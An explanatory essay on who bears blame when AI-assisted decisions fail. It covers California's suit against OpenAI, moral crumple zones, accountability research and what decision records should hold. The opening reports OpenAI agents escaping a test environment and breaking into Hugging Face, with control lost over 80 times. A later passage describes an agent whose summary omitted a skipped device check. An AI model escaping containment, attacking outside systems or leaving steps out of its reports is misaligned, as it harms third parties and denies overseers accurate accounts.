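California's suit against OpenAI concerns a developer whose agents acted with no customer's analyst involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms the community at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

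Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the suit also alleges unfair competition and deception. Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

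These claims are untested, and earlier nuisance cases have had mixed results. California courts held paint manufacturers liable under this theory for promoting lead paint, but a California judge rejected a similar case against opioid makers in 2021. The penalties are also hard to predict, because they depend on what a court counts as a violation. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, which would come to $200,000 for 80 incidents or $2.5 billion for a million misled users. Court-ordered changes to testing could easily matter more to OpenAI than a $200,000 penalty.

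A win for California would not settle who pays at the payroll company, because OpenAI was running its own agents. It was both supplier and operator, so the court does not have to divide blame between a developer and a customer who approved the AI's output. The suit is still relevant to who should pay for poor oversight. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments.

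### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame when something goes wrong, although they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

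One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame went to the operators, who had misjudged the reactor's state partly because of the light. The payroll analyst had a similar problem, since the agent's summary did not mention that the agent had skipped the device check.

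A fatal crash in 2018 makes the idea harder to apply. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving tests. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

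Vasquez had a working brake, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She therefore had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests. But the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Although Uber had also contributed to the crash, only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

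In the security cases, by contrast, blame has mostly gone to senior people. Target's chief information officer and chief executive left within months of its breach becoming public. A security chief can also be a crumple zone if the board refused to pay for the staff who could have prevented the failure. But court cases and news reports are a poor guide to what happens to analysts, because a company can dismiss a junior analyst without outsiders hearing about it.

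To check whether it is blaming the right person, an organisation can ask what other competent people would have done in the same position. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial accepted nearly half of the false benign verdicts, even though they spent about two minutes on each email. If the payroll analyst's colleagues would do much the same, dismissing the analyst would barely reduce the chance of another missed intrusion.

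### Does naming an approver make people more careful?

Many managers would say that somebody has to sign off on a decision, because people take more care when their name is on it. A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick offers some evidence for this. In a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid, participants who expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation bias errors. Holding participants accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not reduce these errors.

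Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to an informed audience whose opinion they don't know. When they know what the audience wants, they tend to go along with it. An analyst whose manager wants short queues could therefore respond to a signature requirement by approving faster.

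Punishing bad outcomes can also distort judgement in the other direction. If analysts lose their jobs over a missed attack but face no penalty for a false alarm, their safest choice is to escalate almost everything, which overloads the queue.

Naming an approver is therefore likely to help if the analyst has the time and evidence to judge, and if managers ask about the reasoning even when the verdict turns out to be right. Some practitioners already say that people feel less accountable for decisions they share with an AI, so dropping names seems unwise. It would be fairer for each approval to name both the analyst, who answers for the judgement, and a manager, who answers for the conditions the analyst works under. At the payroll company, whoever decided that one person could review 360 verdicts in a shift should be as easy to identify as the analyst.

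### What a decision record should hold

An investigator can divide responsibility fairly only by reconstructing what the analyst faced. A signature and a timestamp are not enough. For the payroll company, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Example | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | The agent's summary and the login record, of which the analyst opened only the summary | Whether the analyst could have noticed the missing device check |
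| AI version and verdict | Version 4.2, benign, with a list of the searches it ran | Whether the same fault affected other alerts |
| Time available | 80 seconds on average, 40 used, 57 alerts waiting | Whether careful review was possible |
| The person's reasons | "Known user, usual hours" | Whether the analyst weighed the evidence or repeated the summary |
| Authority to refuse | The analyst could reject or escalate, but had a target of 300 closures a shift | Whether refusing was a realistic choice |

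Software can record everything about an analyst's decision except the reasons. Spending 20 seconds per alert writing them would take two hours of a 360-alert shift, so it makes sense to require reasons only for a random sample of alerts and for those on machines where a missed attack would do serious harm. Even then, analysts in a hurry may paste the same phrase each time. A log of which records they opened is harder to fake, although analysts who know that managers watch it may start opening records just for show.

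The organisation should store the AI's full output and the instructions it was following, because rerunning the alert later may give a different answer. Suppliers often update the models behind their products, and customers can sometimes edit the instructions, as analysts at the university did. The organisation should separately record who approved the use of the agent, what error rates they had seen, and which alerts they allowed it to close.

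Lawyers may object that such records can be used against the company, and the SEC did build much of its complaint against SolarWinds on internal presentations and messages. But the judge in that case looked at what the company had known at the time, and a company that writes less down will struggle to prove what it knew. Records can also protect junior staff, such as an analyst who had twice reported that the queue was too long to review properly.

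The records also have to be kept long enough to cover a whole attack. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for an attack like the one on SolarWinds, which lasted nearly two years. That minimum probably doesn't apply to most security tools anyway.
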